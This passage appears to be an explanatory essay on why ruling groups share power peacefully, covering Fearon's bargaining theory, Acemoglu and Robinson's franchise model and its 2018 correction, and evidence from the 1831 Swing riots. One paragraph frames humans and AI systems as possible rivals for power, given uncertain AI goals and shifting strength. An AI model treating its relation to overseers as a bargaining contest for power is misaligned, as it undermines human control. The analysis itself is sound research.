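# When Ruling Groups Have Shared Power Peacefully, and What This Implies for Humans and AI

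## What does it mean for rulers to share power, and why does it need explaining?

A ruling group shares power when it gives a lasting say in decisions to an excluded group, the people it has governed without one. Many European parliaments did this in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries by extending the vote to more people. Later in the twentieth century, several dictatorships and minority governments did it by negotiating with their opponents. This puzzles political scientists and economists, because a group strong enough to keep others out of government seems to have no reason to let them in.

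In Britain, the Reform Act of 1832 brought the electorate to 813,000 and left some 23 million people without a vote, according to *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000). The Act of 1867 raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and the Act of 1884 doubled it. Members of Parliament elected under the narrower rules voted for each of these laws. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 Act, told Parliament that nobody was more firmly against universal suffrage than he was.

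Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, ask why the British elite would allow democratization if it held power and its interests ran against those of the people without the vote. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, extends the question to every country that has moved from dictatorship to democracy. The incumbents clearly lose from the change, and they should have been strong enough at the outset to prevent it.

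### What counts as sharing authority

A ruler can be generous without sharing power. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, set two requirements for a power-sharing deal. The ruler must share spoils with a challenger, such as income, offices or policies that the challenger wants. The deal must also shift power toward the challenger, so that going back on it would harm the ruler. If the ruler could go back on it freely, they call the deal a "pure spoils transfer", and their clearest example comes from the oil-rich states of the Arabian Peninsula. Saudi citizens get well-paid public jobs and in return stay out of political organisation, but they gain no way to make the government keep providing those jobs.

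Policy concessions belong in the same class. Otto von Bismarck's government in Germany introduced a welfare programme in the 1880s largely to head off revolution. German men over 25 could already vote, but the parliament they elected could not appoint ministers or discuss foreign policy, and landlords controlled voting in the countryside. So a legal right to vote may carry very little authority, and so may other institutions. Meng and colleagues point out that many autocrats' ruling parties do not outlive their founder, and a party that depends on its leader to survive can hardly punish that leader for breaking a promise.

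Authority moves to an excluded group when that group gains control of something the ruler needs, or something the ruler could take back only by accepting some loss. After the revolution of 1688, the English Parliament voted budgets one year at a time and controlled the money for the army, so the Crown could not pay for government without Parliament. The Russian tsar gave away less in 1864 when he created the *zemstvo*, a local assembly, but it could levy taxes and spend them. Weapons can also shift authority, because a rebel army that keeps its guns under a peace treaty can punish the government for breaking it.

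Rulers also lose authority without sharing it. In February 1848 a rising in Paris overthrew King Louis-Philippe, and the new republican government gave the vote to all men. This was replacement by force, since those who widened the vote were not those who had ruled under the king. Such replacement is common. Treisman finds that the forcible removal of incumbents preceded up to 49 percent of democratizations since 1800, depending on how democratization is defined. Foreigners can also force the change. Teele (2020) finds in *Women & the Vote* that a conqueror or colonial power imposed the reform in 28 percent of the countries that have given women the vote.

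Rulers who share power remain part of the new arrangement and still have something to lose, whereas rulers who surrender fully keep no seat, vote or veto. The Swedish Conservatives deliberately kept a share of power in the reform of 1909. They accepted votes for all men in elections to one chamber of parliament but kept their hold on the other through a system that tied voting to tax payments and gave some people several votes. In practice the boundary between sharing and surrender is blurred, because a large enough new electorate can eventually vote the old rulers out of every office, although they keep their own votes and may stand again.

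Few of these concessions came in calm times, so "peaceful" needs a definition too. Sharing counts as peaceful when the ruling group gives way before a revolution, coup or civil war has decided the outcome. A case can still qualify if it involved threats, strikes, riots or even bloodshed, as long as there was no war for control of the state. Britain's 1832 Act followed the Peterloo Massacre of 1819 and the Swing Riots of 1830, a wave of unrest among farm workers. Acemoglu and Robinson quote a historical verdict that democracy in Sweden won "without a revolution—but not without the threat of a revolution".

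Denmark in 1848 is a good test of the definition because the king was frightened but gave way peacefully. Aidt, Leon and colleagues recount in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that he had watched costly clashes break out in Vienna on 13 March and in Berlin on 18 March. On 21 March he offered a liberal constitution to the crowds outside his palace. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, asks whether excluded groups won the vote by threatening revolution or received it from willing elites, and either can happen peacefully.

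Most research on peaceful power sharing studies two forms. Franchise extension legally gives the vote to people who lacked it, as when the 1867 Act made working-class voters the majority in every British urban constituency. In a pacted transition, rulers and opposition negotiate the terms of a change of regime, as when South Africa's white minority government and the African National Congress agreed on the rules for the 1994 election, the country's first with voters of all races.

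### Why does anyone fight?

Fighting instead of sharing power is just as hard to explain. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) is the standard treatment. It concerns states, but its argument needs only two parties, something they both want, and a destructive way of settling who gets it. Fearon starts from the fact that fighting wastes lives and wealth. Whatever settlement a war produces, both sides would have been better off reaching it without the war, even if the winner gained more than it lost by fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from agreeing beforehand. It isn't enough that each side expected to profit, or that no higher authority stood in the way.

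The argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Let everything in dispute between a ruling group and an excluded group be worth 1, and let *x* be the share that the ruling group keeps. If they fight, the ruling group wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs the ruling group *c*<sub>R</sub> and the excluded group *c*<sub>E</sub>, measured on the same scale, so that a cost of 0.1 equals a tenth of all that is at stake. On average, then, a fight is worth *p* − *c*<sub>R</sub> to the ruling group and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>E</sub> to the excluded group. Both do better with a peaceful split whenever

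*p* − *c*<sub>R</sub> < *x* < *p* + *c*<sub>E</sub>.

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Suppose the ruling group would win with probability 0.7 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. The range then runs from 0.6 to 0.8.

| Outcome | Ruling group gets | Excluded group gets | Who would rather fight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fight (on average) | 0.60 | 0.20 | |
| Ruling group keeps everything | 1.00 | 0 | Excluded group |
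| Split inside the range | 0.75 | 0.25 | Neither |
| Another split inside the range | 0.65 | 0.35 | Neither |
| Equal split | 0.50 | 0.50 | Ruling group |
| Full surrender | 0 | 1.00 | Ruling group |

The fight leaves only 0.8 for the two sides to divide. Settling saves them the other 0.2, which is also the width of the range of settlements that both prefer to fighting.

Part of the puzzle about generous rulers dissolves at this point. A ruling group that keeps everything is outside the range, because the excluded group would do better by fighting, poor as its chances are. Even a ruler who would probably win should therefore concede something. How much depends on who controls the bargaining: if the ruling group can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and knows exactly what the other side will accept, it keeps 0.8 and gives up no more than it must. And if the excluded group is weak enough,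 it gets nothing. Raise the ruler's chance of winning to 0.95 and leave the costs alone, and a fight is worth −0.05 to the excluded group, which will put up with total exclusion. What the excluded group needs is leverage, the ability to withhold something the other side needs or to impose costs on it. (None of this explains why a ruler would concede authority when money might do.)

The range exists only if neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and the two can divide what they are fighting over. A country has only one throne, but rivals could in principle take turns on it. Fearon discusses the quarrel over which prince should rule Spain, which set off the Franco-Prussian War. Custom and domestic politics made taking turns unacceptable there, but in most disputes the parties can add money or other issues to even out a deal. The Swedish reform also suggests that political authority is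 easier to divide than a throne. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that supposedly indivisible stakes are really commitment problems, which come up below.

A more serious problem, at least for rulers, is that Fearon treats each side as a single actor that bears its own costs of fighting, but leaders often leave those costs to soldiers and citizens. Fearon sets this aside, though he says he thinks it is very important in practice. In the example, a ruling group that bore none of the cost would accept nothing below 0.7, which would remove half of the bargaining range.

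### How the two sides miss a deal

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational opponents might fail to settle inside the range. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and determination, and can gain by misstating it.

Suppose the ruling group still puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while the excluded group, knowing how many soldiers would desert to it, puts its own chance at 0.6. The ruling group will insist on a share of at least 0.6 and the excluded group on at least 0.5. Those demands add up to 1.1, so no split can meet both. Something like this happened before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But telling the Russians this would not have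 convinced them, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it.

A fight can also break out when both sides agree about who would win. In the example, the ruling group might be unsure how much a fight would harm the excluded group. If the harm is 0.1, the excluded group will let the ruling group keep up to 0.8. If the harm is 0.25, it will let the ruling group keep up to 0.95. A ruling group that thinks the greater harm is 70 percent likely can take a safe 0.8, or demand 0.95 and face a fight worth 0.6 to it if the excluded group refuses. Demanding 0.95 yields 0.845 on average, so a perfectly rational ruling group accepts a 30 percent chance of a fight that both sides would have given something up to avoid.

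A ruler can't find out whether an excluded group would revolt by asking it, because a group that would never revolt still has good reason to say it will. Fearon shows that a ruler in this position learns nothing from statements that require no sacrifice. Acts that do require sacrifice are more convincing, because a group that was bluffing might not be willing to make it. States mobilise troops to show that they are willing to fight, and by the same logic a government learns more from a mass strike than from a petition. But such acts can themselves start the fight.

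Commitment problems are the other reason, and they arise even when nobody is hiding anything. Both sides can see a deal that is better than fighting, but they can also see that one of them will later have reason to break it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise. An advantage to striking first can also rule out a deal in the numerical example. If the ruling group would win with probability 0.85 by attacking first but only 0.55 by attacking second, it needs a share of at least 0.75 not to attack, and the excluded group needs at least 0.35. These shares add up to more than 1, so no division satisfies both groups. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every deal on their own, and thinks they more likely narrow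 the range of possible deals and make other problems worse. He gives more weight to shifting power, a change in relative strength that lets one side demand better terms later.

No government stands above states to enforce their agreements. The position is much the same inside a dictatorship, where, as Meng and colleagues stress, no independent body can make the ruler keep an agreement. In *Fighting rather than bargaining*, Fearon therefore groups revolutions and coups with wars as fights that a commitment problem can cause. For example, the rich may promise the poor a share of future income, but they cannot bind themselves to pay it once the poor are no longer organised enough to revolt.

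Researchers have begun to ask the same questions about humans and AI systems, because developers are building systems that may match or exceed people in the abilities that power depends on, and either side might end up stronger. Both obstacles to a bargain look severe in this case, because people cannot yet reliably tell what an AI system can do or what its goals are, and the balance of strength could shift within a few years.

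## Why would rulers give away the vote rather than money?

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that paying people not to revolt can fail because the rulers can stop paying once the danger has passed. This seems to make money a smaller concession than the vote, which new voters keep after the threat ends. But the excluded group also knows that the payments can stop, so it may refuse them and hold out for something the rulers cannot easily take back.

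They make the argument with a small formal model. Most disputes about it turn on particular assumptions, so the details matter.

### Rich, poor and a threat that comes and goes

The model divides a society into a poor majority and a rich minority that holds all political power. Everyone owns capital, which earns more in the market than at home. The state can tax only market income, so if the tax rate is too high, people use their capital at home and the state collects nothing. The state pays out its revenue in equal shares, so any tax moves income from the rich to the poor.

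The poor can also revolt. A revolt always succeeds and the rich lose everything, but it destroys some or all of the capital the poor are trying to seize. In a threatening year enough capital would survive to make revolt tempting, while in a calm year none would, so nobody revolts. Each year is threatening with probability *q*, whatever happened the year before.

Each year runs as follows:

1. Both groups learn whether the year is threatening.
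2. The rich decide whether to give everyone the vote. If they don't, they set the tax rate.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they stay quiet and have the vote, they set the tax rate, because they are the majority.
4. People put their capital to work and collect their income.

In a calm year, the rich neither pay transfers nor extend the vote. In a threatening year, they can do nothing, pay transfers for as long as the threat lasts, or extend the vote, which they can never withdraw.

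Suppose, for example, that 80 percent of people are poor and own 1 unit of capital each, while each rich person owns 11, so the average is 3. A unit of capital earns 1 a year in the market and 0.6 at home. The highest workable tax is 40 percent, because above that rate people would earn more from home production. A revolt in a threatening year leaves 40 percent of the capital intact. People value income a year from now at 0.9 of the same income today.

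| Situation | Each poor person's yearly income | Each rich person's yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| The rich rule and pay nothing | 1 | 11 |
| The poor have revolted | 1.5 | 0 |
| The poor have the vote | 1.8 | 7.8 |

After a revolt, the surviving capital earns 1.2 per head of the whole population, and the poor divide it among themselves, getting 1.5 each. Under democracy, they vote for the 40 percent tax, which pays everyone 1.2. A poor person also keeps 0.6 of their own earnings, for a total of 1.8, while a rich person keeps 6.6, for a total of 7.8. Doing nothing in a threatening year is the worst choice for the rich, because the poor would revolt to get 1.5 instead of 1.

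### Why a promise of money fails

The rich could respond to a threat by taxing themselves at 40 percent and keeping power. Each poor person would then get 1.8 that year, just as in a democracy, and if the rich paid every year, nobody would revolt. But the next year may be calm, and then the rich will have nothing to fear and no reason to pay. The poor can foresee this, even though the rich may well mean what they promise during the crisis.

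So the value of the promise depends on how often the threat returns. With a discount factor of 0.9, the present year makes up 0.1 of the value of a steady income and all later years together make up 0.9. The poor will receive transfers this year and in a fraction *q* of later years. At the highest workable tax, each transfer raises a poor person's income by 0.8. Ruling without the vote can therefore give the poor at most an average of

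1 + 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9*q*).

A revolt gives them 1.5. The two are equal when *q* is about 0.58, and this is the threshold that Acemoglu and Robinson call *q*\*. If *v*<sub>N</sub>, *v*<sub>R</sub> and *v*<sub>D</sub> are the yearly incomes of the poor with no concession, after a revolt and under democracy, and *β* is the discount factor, then

*q*\* = 1 − (*v*<sub>D</sub> − *v*<sub>R</sub>) / [*β*(*v*<sub>D</sub> − *v*<sub>N</sub>)].

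If the threat appears one year in four, the most the rich can offer in money averages 1.26, and the poor would revolt. Giving the poor the vote yields them an average of 1.8, because they will still be the majority in calm years.

If a court could enforce the rich group's promises, the rich could guarantee each poor person 1.5 a year forever. This would cost each rich person 2 a year and leave them with 9, more than the 7.8 they get under democracy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), published when Acemoglu and Robinson shared the prize with Simon Johnson, reaches the same result in a one-round version of the model, where rulers never extend the vote if both sides can make binding promises, however little a revolt would cost.

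In his lectures *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, Acemoglu (2026) explains the argument using two kinds of power. *De facto* power comes from the ability to organise, strike or revolt, and it can vanish in a year. *De jure* power comes from formal rules and usually lasts longer. An excluded group with a brief advantage wants to turn its *de facto* power into *de jure* power while it can.

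Giving poor people the vote prevents a revolt only if democracy gives them at least as much as a revolt would. If capital earned 0.7 at home instead of 0.6, voters could tax at no more than 30 percent, and the threshold would rise to about 0.81. At 0.8, democracy would give each poor person only 1.4 a year, which is less than a revolt would give them, so the vote would not prevent one.

### Why a frequent threat makes the vote less likely

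Surprisingly, a weak opposition wins the vote sooner in the model than a strong and permanent one. If three years in four are threatening, the poor can count on being paid in most years, because the rich will keep having reason to pay. A transfer worth about 0.65 to each poor person in every threatening year then leaves the poor as well off as a revolt would. Counting from a threatening year, the rich keep power and average 9 a year, so they have no reason to give away the vote and accept 7.8.

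Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate this with Germany. In the late nineteenth century, it had a strong labour movement and the largest left-wing party in Europe, the Social Democrats, while Britain and France had no strong socialist parties. Yet Britain and France extended the vote, while Bismarck offered German workers social insurance instead. In their account, German workers could expect the benefits to continue because the government would keep fearing them. Germany became a full democracy only in 1919, after military defeat had set off far greater unrest.

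Germany is consistent with the frequency argument, but one country cannot separate it from other explanations. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) points out that Bismarck banned the party he was trying to outbid. A ban is meant to make the threat rarer, and in the model a rarer threat makes promises of transfers less believable. German men also had the vote already, so the government was instead withholding a parliament with real power. And Acemoglu and Robinson themselves remark that social security seems harder to cut than other kinds of redistribution. If that was true in the 1880s, workers had a reason to trust the insurance scheme even if they could not threaten the government every year.

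### The correction

The central result of the 2000 paper was partly wrong, and Acemoglu and Robinson issued a correction, which Robinson posted online in June 2018. The original Proposition 1 held that rulers always grant the vote when the threat is rarer than *q*\* and always pay transfers when it is more frequent. The claim about transfers still holds, but the claim about the vote fails for threats of middling frequency.

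To see why, suppose the threat of revolt appears three years in ten and everyone expects the rich to grant the vote whenever it does. If the rich instead pay the maximum transfer in a threatening year, the poor get 1.8 that year and still expect the vote at the next threat. Together these are worth an average of 1.66 a year, more than the 1.5 from a revolt, so the poor wait. The rich therefore gain by withholding the vote, and people can't keep expecting them to grant it at every threat. But the rich can't withhold it every time either, because transfers alone would average only about 1.3 a year and the poor would revolt.

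In the only stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably. In the example, the rich grant the vote in about 25 percent of threatening years. In about 70 percent, they pay transfers and the poor don't revolt. In the other 5 percent, they pay transfers and the poor revolt anyway. Over the long run, about one such society in six ends in revolution instead of democracy, even though both sides know all the facts and neither makes a mistake.

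| How often the threat appears (*q*) | Original result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.12 | The vote | The vote |
| About 0.12 to 0.58 | The vote | Sometimes the vote, sometimes transfers, with some risk of revolt |
| Above about 0.58 | Transfers | Transfers |

The correction narrows the range in which the model guarantees a peaceful extension of the vote, by almost four fifths in the example. The surprising link between frequent threats and fewer extensions of the vote still holds, because the chance that the rich grant the vote falls steadily as *q* rises through the middle range.

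In *Democratization as a Continuous Choice*, Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2020) responded to the correction by questioning a different feature of the model, the all-or-nothing choice between full democracy and none. They had already built a version in which rulers choose how much representation to grant, for *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, a 2018 study of Russian local assemblies. That study's results fit the model only in part. Scott Gehlbach, who co-wrote both papers, explains in a Broadstreet blog post, *A Bit More about Theory in Historical Political Economy*, that the probability of democratization in the corrected model closely tracks the amount of representation rulers choose in the continuous version. In both, the excluded group gains less when the threat is more frequent. The comment leaves the correction's mathematics alone but offers a more natural way to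 picture the middle range, in which rulers may grant a partial say instead of gambling between full democracy and none, as they do in the original model.

Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge in a footnote that giving the vote to only some citizens has no commitment value in their model unless it makes the poor a majority of voters. Britain's 1832 Act did not do this, so it had no commitment value by their standard. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that adding a middle class would let the model handle gradual reform. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, also disputes their evidence about the Act, arguing that they misinterpret the statements by Earl Grey that they cite as proof that he feared rebellion.

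### Memory, failure and repression

The threshold depends on a technical restriction. In the main version of the model, each side considers only the present situation, so the poor never punish the rich for having stopped payments in a calm year. In an appendix, Acemoglu and Robinson remove this restriction. The rich may then keep paying something in calm years, because if they stop, the poor will make them give up power at the next opportunity.

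In the example, this lets money alone keep the peace whenever the threat appears more than about 15 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent before. The commitment problem remains for rarer threats, because a punishment that may be decades away does little to restrain rulers. But the 58 percent figure overstates how often rulers must give up the vote, at least where an excluded group can remember a broken promise and organise in response.

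The argument assumes that a revolt is certain to succeed, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls a strong assumption that does not match real events very well. If a failed revolt left them with nothing, the poor in the example would need better than a two-in-three chance of success for a revolt to beat, on average, their present income of 1. Rulers would give weaker movements neither money nor votes. The rest of the argument still applies when the odds are good enough.

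The assumption that each class acts as one person is harder to defend. Acemoglu and Robinson reason that the poor can refuse a share of the spoils to anyone who stayed at home, so nobody gains by leaving the fighting to others. They admit that a coordination problem remains, because each person may stay at home if they expect everyone else to. In a later model, Buchheim and Ulbricht treat revolt as a coordination problem and also let rulers admit any number of outsiders. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes another later model, by Ellis and Fender, in which each poor person has some private information about the regime's strength. They decide in turn whether to rebel, after seeing what earlier people did. A run of early rebels can persuade the rest to join, even if their own information suggests they shouldn't.

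In the model, the rich also agree with one another, but real elites split into parties and factions, some of which stood to gain from new voters.

Uncertainty about strength also supports a different explanation of why money fails. In *Democratization or Repression?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) propose that small concessions look like weakness. A ruler who offers a little encourages the opposition to demand more, so the choice is between repression and the most generous concession available, which is full democracy. On this account, money fails because offering it makes the ruler look weak now, not because the ruler might break promises later. Bismarck's social insurance is hard to reconcile with this account, because it was the kind of limited concession that should have invited larger demands.

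The 2000 model leaves out repression. Acemoglu adds it in the lectures as an option that always prevents revolt but costs everyone a share of that year's income. This creates a serious difficulty in the worked example, because the rich can do better by repressing than by giving away the vote. Suppose the threat appears one year in ten, which is rare enough for the corrected model to guarantee the vote. If the rich repressed every time and lost half that year's income, they would still average almost 10 a year, compared with 7.8 under democracy. They would come out ahead even if every crackdown cost them a whole year's income. When the threat is rare, promises of money are worthless, but repression is also cheap because the rulers seldom need it.

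Rulers in such a case would choose to extend the vote only if repression did damage that outlasted the year or carried a real risk of failure. In the lectures, rulers extend the vote only when repression costs enough. Inequality makes them less willing to do so, because a more unequal society would vote for higher taxes and the rich would have more to lose. Very equal societies don't democratize either, since the poor have too little to gain from a revolt to pose a threat. Democracy therefore emerges at intermediate levels of inequality.

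### When the old rulers take the vote back

The argument depends on the vote lasting. If the rich could cancel it in the next calm year, it would be worth no more than a promise of money. Acemoglu and Robinson justify the assumption by arguing that it becomes difficult to exclude people once they have formed parties. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences adds that citizens gain more control over the army, and that all 27 countries that counted as democracies in 1920 were democracies in 2020. That figure compares only two dates, so a country that lost its democracy in the 1930s and recovered it after 1945 would count as a success.

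France is a counterexample. In 1850, two years after all men gained the vote, new restrictions took it away from 2.8 million of them. Louis Napoleon's coup followed in 1851.

The worked example also depends heavily on the assumption that the rich can't reverse democracy. Democracy costs each rich person 3.2 a year. A coup that wiped out a full year of their income would pay for itself in about three years, as long as they then stayed in power. Nothing else in the example would stop them from staging one.

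Acemoglu and Robinson drop that rule in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000). The economy now moves between normal times and recessions. Coups and revolts both destroy part of a year's income, so people have less to lose from them in a recession. A recession can therefore force the rich to concede democracy when they rule, or give them the chance to seize power back once democracy is in place.

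The poor now have the problem that the rich had before. They would like to promise low taxes so that the rich will not overthrow democracy. But the rich know that the majority will want to raise taxes again once the economy recovers and the rich would lose too much from a coup. They may therefore launch a coup that leaves society as a whole worse off. The danger is greatest in very unequal countries, where voters want the highest taxes, and these countries can switch repeatedly between democracy and undemocratic rule. Argentina is the main example. Universal male suffrage took effect there in 1912, and coups overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976, with returns to democracy in 1946, 1973 and 1983.

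Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that land reform or wider education could stabilise a democracy, because a more equal society would vote for lower taxes and the rich would have less reason to overthrow the government. But elites who see such a reform coming may stage a coup before it takes effect. The paper lists Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 as examples.

Old rulers can also leave the vote in place and work around it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a 2008 model by the same two economists in which an elite spends money on informal power, such as lobbying or intimidation, to make up for the formal power it has lost. In the simplest version, which Acemoglu sets out in the lectures, the elite spends just enough extra to cancel the citizens' advantage, so policies that favour the elite are as likely under democracy as without it. The example is the American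 South after the Civil War, where former slaves gained the vote but planters kept a low-wage plantation economy through violence, limits on workers' freedom to move and eventually the removal of voting rights. If democracy limits what an elite can do informally, the vote does shift policy. The value of the vote as a commitment therefore depends on how well other institutions restrain the people who granted it.

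### England after 1688

Douglass North and Barry Weingast had earlier argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that institutions could make the English Crown's promises believable, and Acemoglu and Robinson cite this as a related argument. The Stuart kings had forced wealthy subjects to lend to them, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payments to his bankers. The power to break its promises hurt the Crown financially, because lenders who expect a king to default either refuse to lend or charge high interest.

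Once Parliament controlled the budget after 1688, the king could no longer rewrite the terms of a loan on his own. Parliament had also just helped replace one king and could threaten to do it again. North and Weingast argue that these limits made the Crown richer, since lenders now had reason to trust it. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697.

Like extending the vote, the bargain let a ruler gain something by losing the power to break a promise. But Parliament represented property owners, many of whom already had political influence, and the poor gained no vote from the change. Parliament's control over the Crown's income protected the lenders, and Parliament could use that control every year without organising a revolt.

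The main objection is that if the new rules had made the Crown trustworthy, it should soon have been able to borrow cheaply. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in a 2006 study that interest rates on British government debt stayed high and unstable for about four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and political instability. Lenders did supply far more money than before, so the reforms may well have helped, but many of them seem to have wanted to see the arrangement survive a few crises before they fully trusted it. New voters have the same reason to be cautious, whereas the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's original model can be certain from the first day that nobody will take the vote away.

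## Did the threat of revolt win the vote?

Many reforms have followed riots, but that alone does not show that fear of revolt caused them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers extend the vote because they expect a revolt if they don't. Researchers cannot observe that expectation. They can count riots and strikes, but these are only a rough guide to it. A government may have little fear of riots that it knows it can put down. It may also fear a revolt while its own country is quiet, because a neighbouring king has just been overthrown. If it responds early enough with concessions or arrests, it may prevent the unrest that researchers would have counted.

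Unrest and reform can also share a cause. An economic slump can bring hungry crowds onto the streets and turn voters against a government that opposes reform. Sometimes the prospect of reform produces the unrest. Before Britain's 1867 Reform Act, the Reform League called a meeting in Hyde Park to demand the vote that ended in a major clash with the police. A count of such clashes partly measures how much support reform already had.

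### Revolutions next door

Przeworski's data are the broadest, covering the whole world since the first representative institutions. Przeworski uses statistics and what the people involved said at the time to conclude that rulers extended the vote to poorer classes in response to revolutionary threats. In this account, the poor fought their way into representative institutions, and different political parties then organised them. Votes for women seem to have had more to do with winning elections.

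Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, point out that Przeworski measures the threat by riots and strikes, tests it on the period after the First World War, and, to keep as many cases as possible, compares it with suffrage without controlling for anything else. Without controls, a correlation between unrest and suffrage could come from a shared cause. Aidt and Jensen cite an earlier study by Kim that linked strikes to suffrage reform in 12 Western European countries. The link no longer held once the analysis allowed for lasting differences between countries or for shocks that hit them all at once.

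Aidt and Jensen's solution is to ignore a country's domestic unrest and count revolutions elsewhere in Europe. Both the Dutch king and his opponents learn from a revolution in Paris that a revolt can succeed, but Dutch politics did not cause that revolution. Aidt and Jensen count an event as revolutionary if, for at least a month, two or more armed blocs with substantial popular support each controlled important parts of the state. They find 42 such events between 1820 and 1938 and base their main results on the 16 largest.

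In 12 Western European countries, one more revolution abroad was associated with a rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It also raised the odds of a major suffrage reform that year by 75 percent. Such reforms were rare, so the absolute change was small. A country with a 3 percent chance of reform in an ordinary year would have about a 5 percent chance after one more revolution abroad. Aidt and Jensen also report a long-run effect of around 30 percentage points if the threat recurs every year.

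The spread of liberal ideas across Europe could instead explain both the revolutions in some countries and the reforms in others. Aidt and Jensen find that their result holds when they account for the number of liberal and radical writers, politicians and scholars from each country, including those in exile. They also compare countries only with one another in the same year, so that a mood common to all of Europe cannot explain the difference. The estimated effect is then slightly smaller and less certain. Revolutions had more effect on nearby countries than on distant ones, and they led to less reform where incomes were more unequal and the rich had more to fear from new voters. We would expect both patterns if rulers were reacting to danger.

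The order of events in 1848 also fits the idea that the threat of revolt won the vote. Revolution broke out in Paris on 22 February and in the German states on 3 March, and by the end of March the governments of Luxembourg, Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium had announced concessions. Switzerland had begun its reform before the Paris revolution, after a civil war.

Although the sample covers 1,069 country-years, the evidence is limited because the large revolutions cluster in a few periods, mainly around 1820, 1830, 1848 and the First World War. It is therefore hard to rule out completely other explanations based on what was happening across Europe in those years, although leaving out everything after 1913 hardly changes the result. The effect gets smaller when Aidt and Jensen widen the sample to as many as 21 countries, including Russia, Spain and the Balkan states. They suggest that rulers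 there relied more on repression, which the two researchers could not measure.

Aidt and Jensen acknowledge that their results could be explained another way. News of a revolution may give an argument to members of the ruling group who already wanted reform, rather than frighten the whole group. Those members can tell their opponents that the alternative is an uprising. Comparing whole countries cannot separate these two effects, but studying how individual places voted can come closer.

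### The Swing riots and the election of 1831

Britain's Reform Act of 1832 nearly failed several times. The House of Commons first approved the bill on 22 March 1831 by 302 votes to 301. Earl Grey knew that a majority of one would not get it through the House of Lords, so he asked the king to call an election, which became in effect a referendum on reform. Grey's Whigs and a handful of Radicals supported the bill, and nearly all the Tories opposed it. At most 3 percent of the English population could vote, and in many places a wealthy patron chose the member of Parliament.

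After the election of summer 1830, farm labourers rioted across much of southern and eastern England. They burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money from farmers and parsons, often in the name of a mythical avenger called Captain Swing. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) mapped 2,818 of these riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They tested whether the Whigs did better in the 1831 election where there were more riots nearby, allowing for how each constituency had voted in 1826 and for its MPs' earlier support for reform.

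The Swing riots are a better test than the Hyde Park clash because the rioters were mostly not campaigning for the vote. A royal commission later examined 410 cases and attributed 300 to low wages and unemployment. The riots began in August 1830 at Sevenoaks in Kent and spread along the roads as labourers saw or heard what others were doing. So where the riots happened did not depend only on where people already wanted reform.

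The Whigs and Radicals' share of seats in the average constituency rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. Aidt and Franck use three methods to estimate how much of this rise the riots caused. The first is an ordinary regression. The second matches constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none. The third predicts the number of riots from a constituency's distance by road from Sevenoaks, then relates that prediction to the vote. This removes the influence of local conditions as long as distance affected the election only through the riots.

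| Method | Estimated effect on the Whig and Radical share | Part of the 13.7-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.47 points for each riot nearby | About a third |
| Matching | About 14 points where there was more than one riot | About three quarters |
| Distance from Sevenoaks | 2.5 points for each riot nearby | More than all of it |

The regression explains less than two fifths of the rise on Aidt and Franck's own figures, although they say that even this estimate explains about half. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which accounts for 4.5 points, and the 5.2 points they use instead is still under two fifths of the total. The third estimate looks too large. Taken literally, it means that without the riots the Whigs would have lost about ten points between the two elections, when they had just taken office and reform was popular. The effect of distance from Sevenoaks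 is also hard to separate from that of distance from the south-east in general.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Riots near a constituency did not predict how it voted in 1826, in 1830 (before almost all of the riots), or in 1835. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no clear difference, which suggests that voters reacted to what they had seen for themselves. The result also holds when Aidt and Franck allow for local petitions about slavery, religion and reform.

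Surprisingly, the frightened voters backed a bill that offered nothing to the rioters, who were landless labourers. In the towns it gave the vote to householders with property worth at least £10 a year, and in the counties to people who paid £50 in rent. The electorate grew from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent. Meanwhile the Whig government sent troops against the rioters, with the Tories' tacit support. Aidt and Franck argue that voters feared the rural poor would ally with discontented people higher up the social scale who could lead a revolution. Giving some of those potential leaders the vote would leave the labourers without them.

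Here, a threat from one excluded group won the vote for another. The original model does not allow for this outcome because it treats the poor as a single group.

### More unrest, fewer seats

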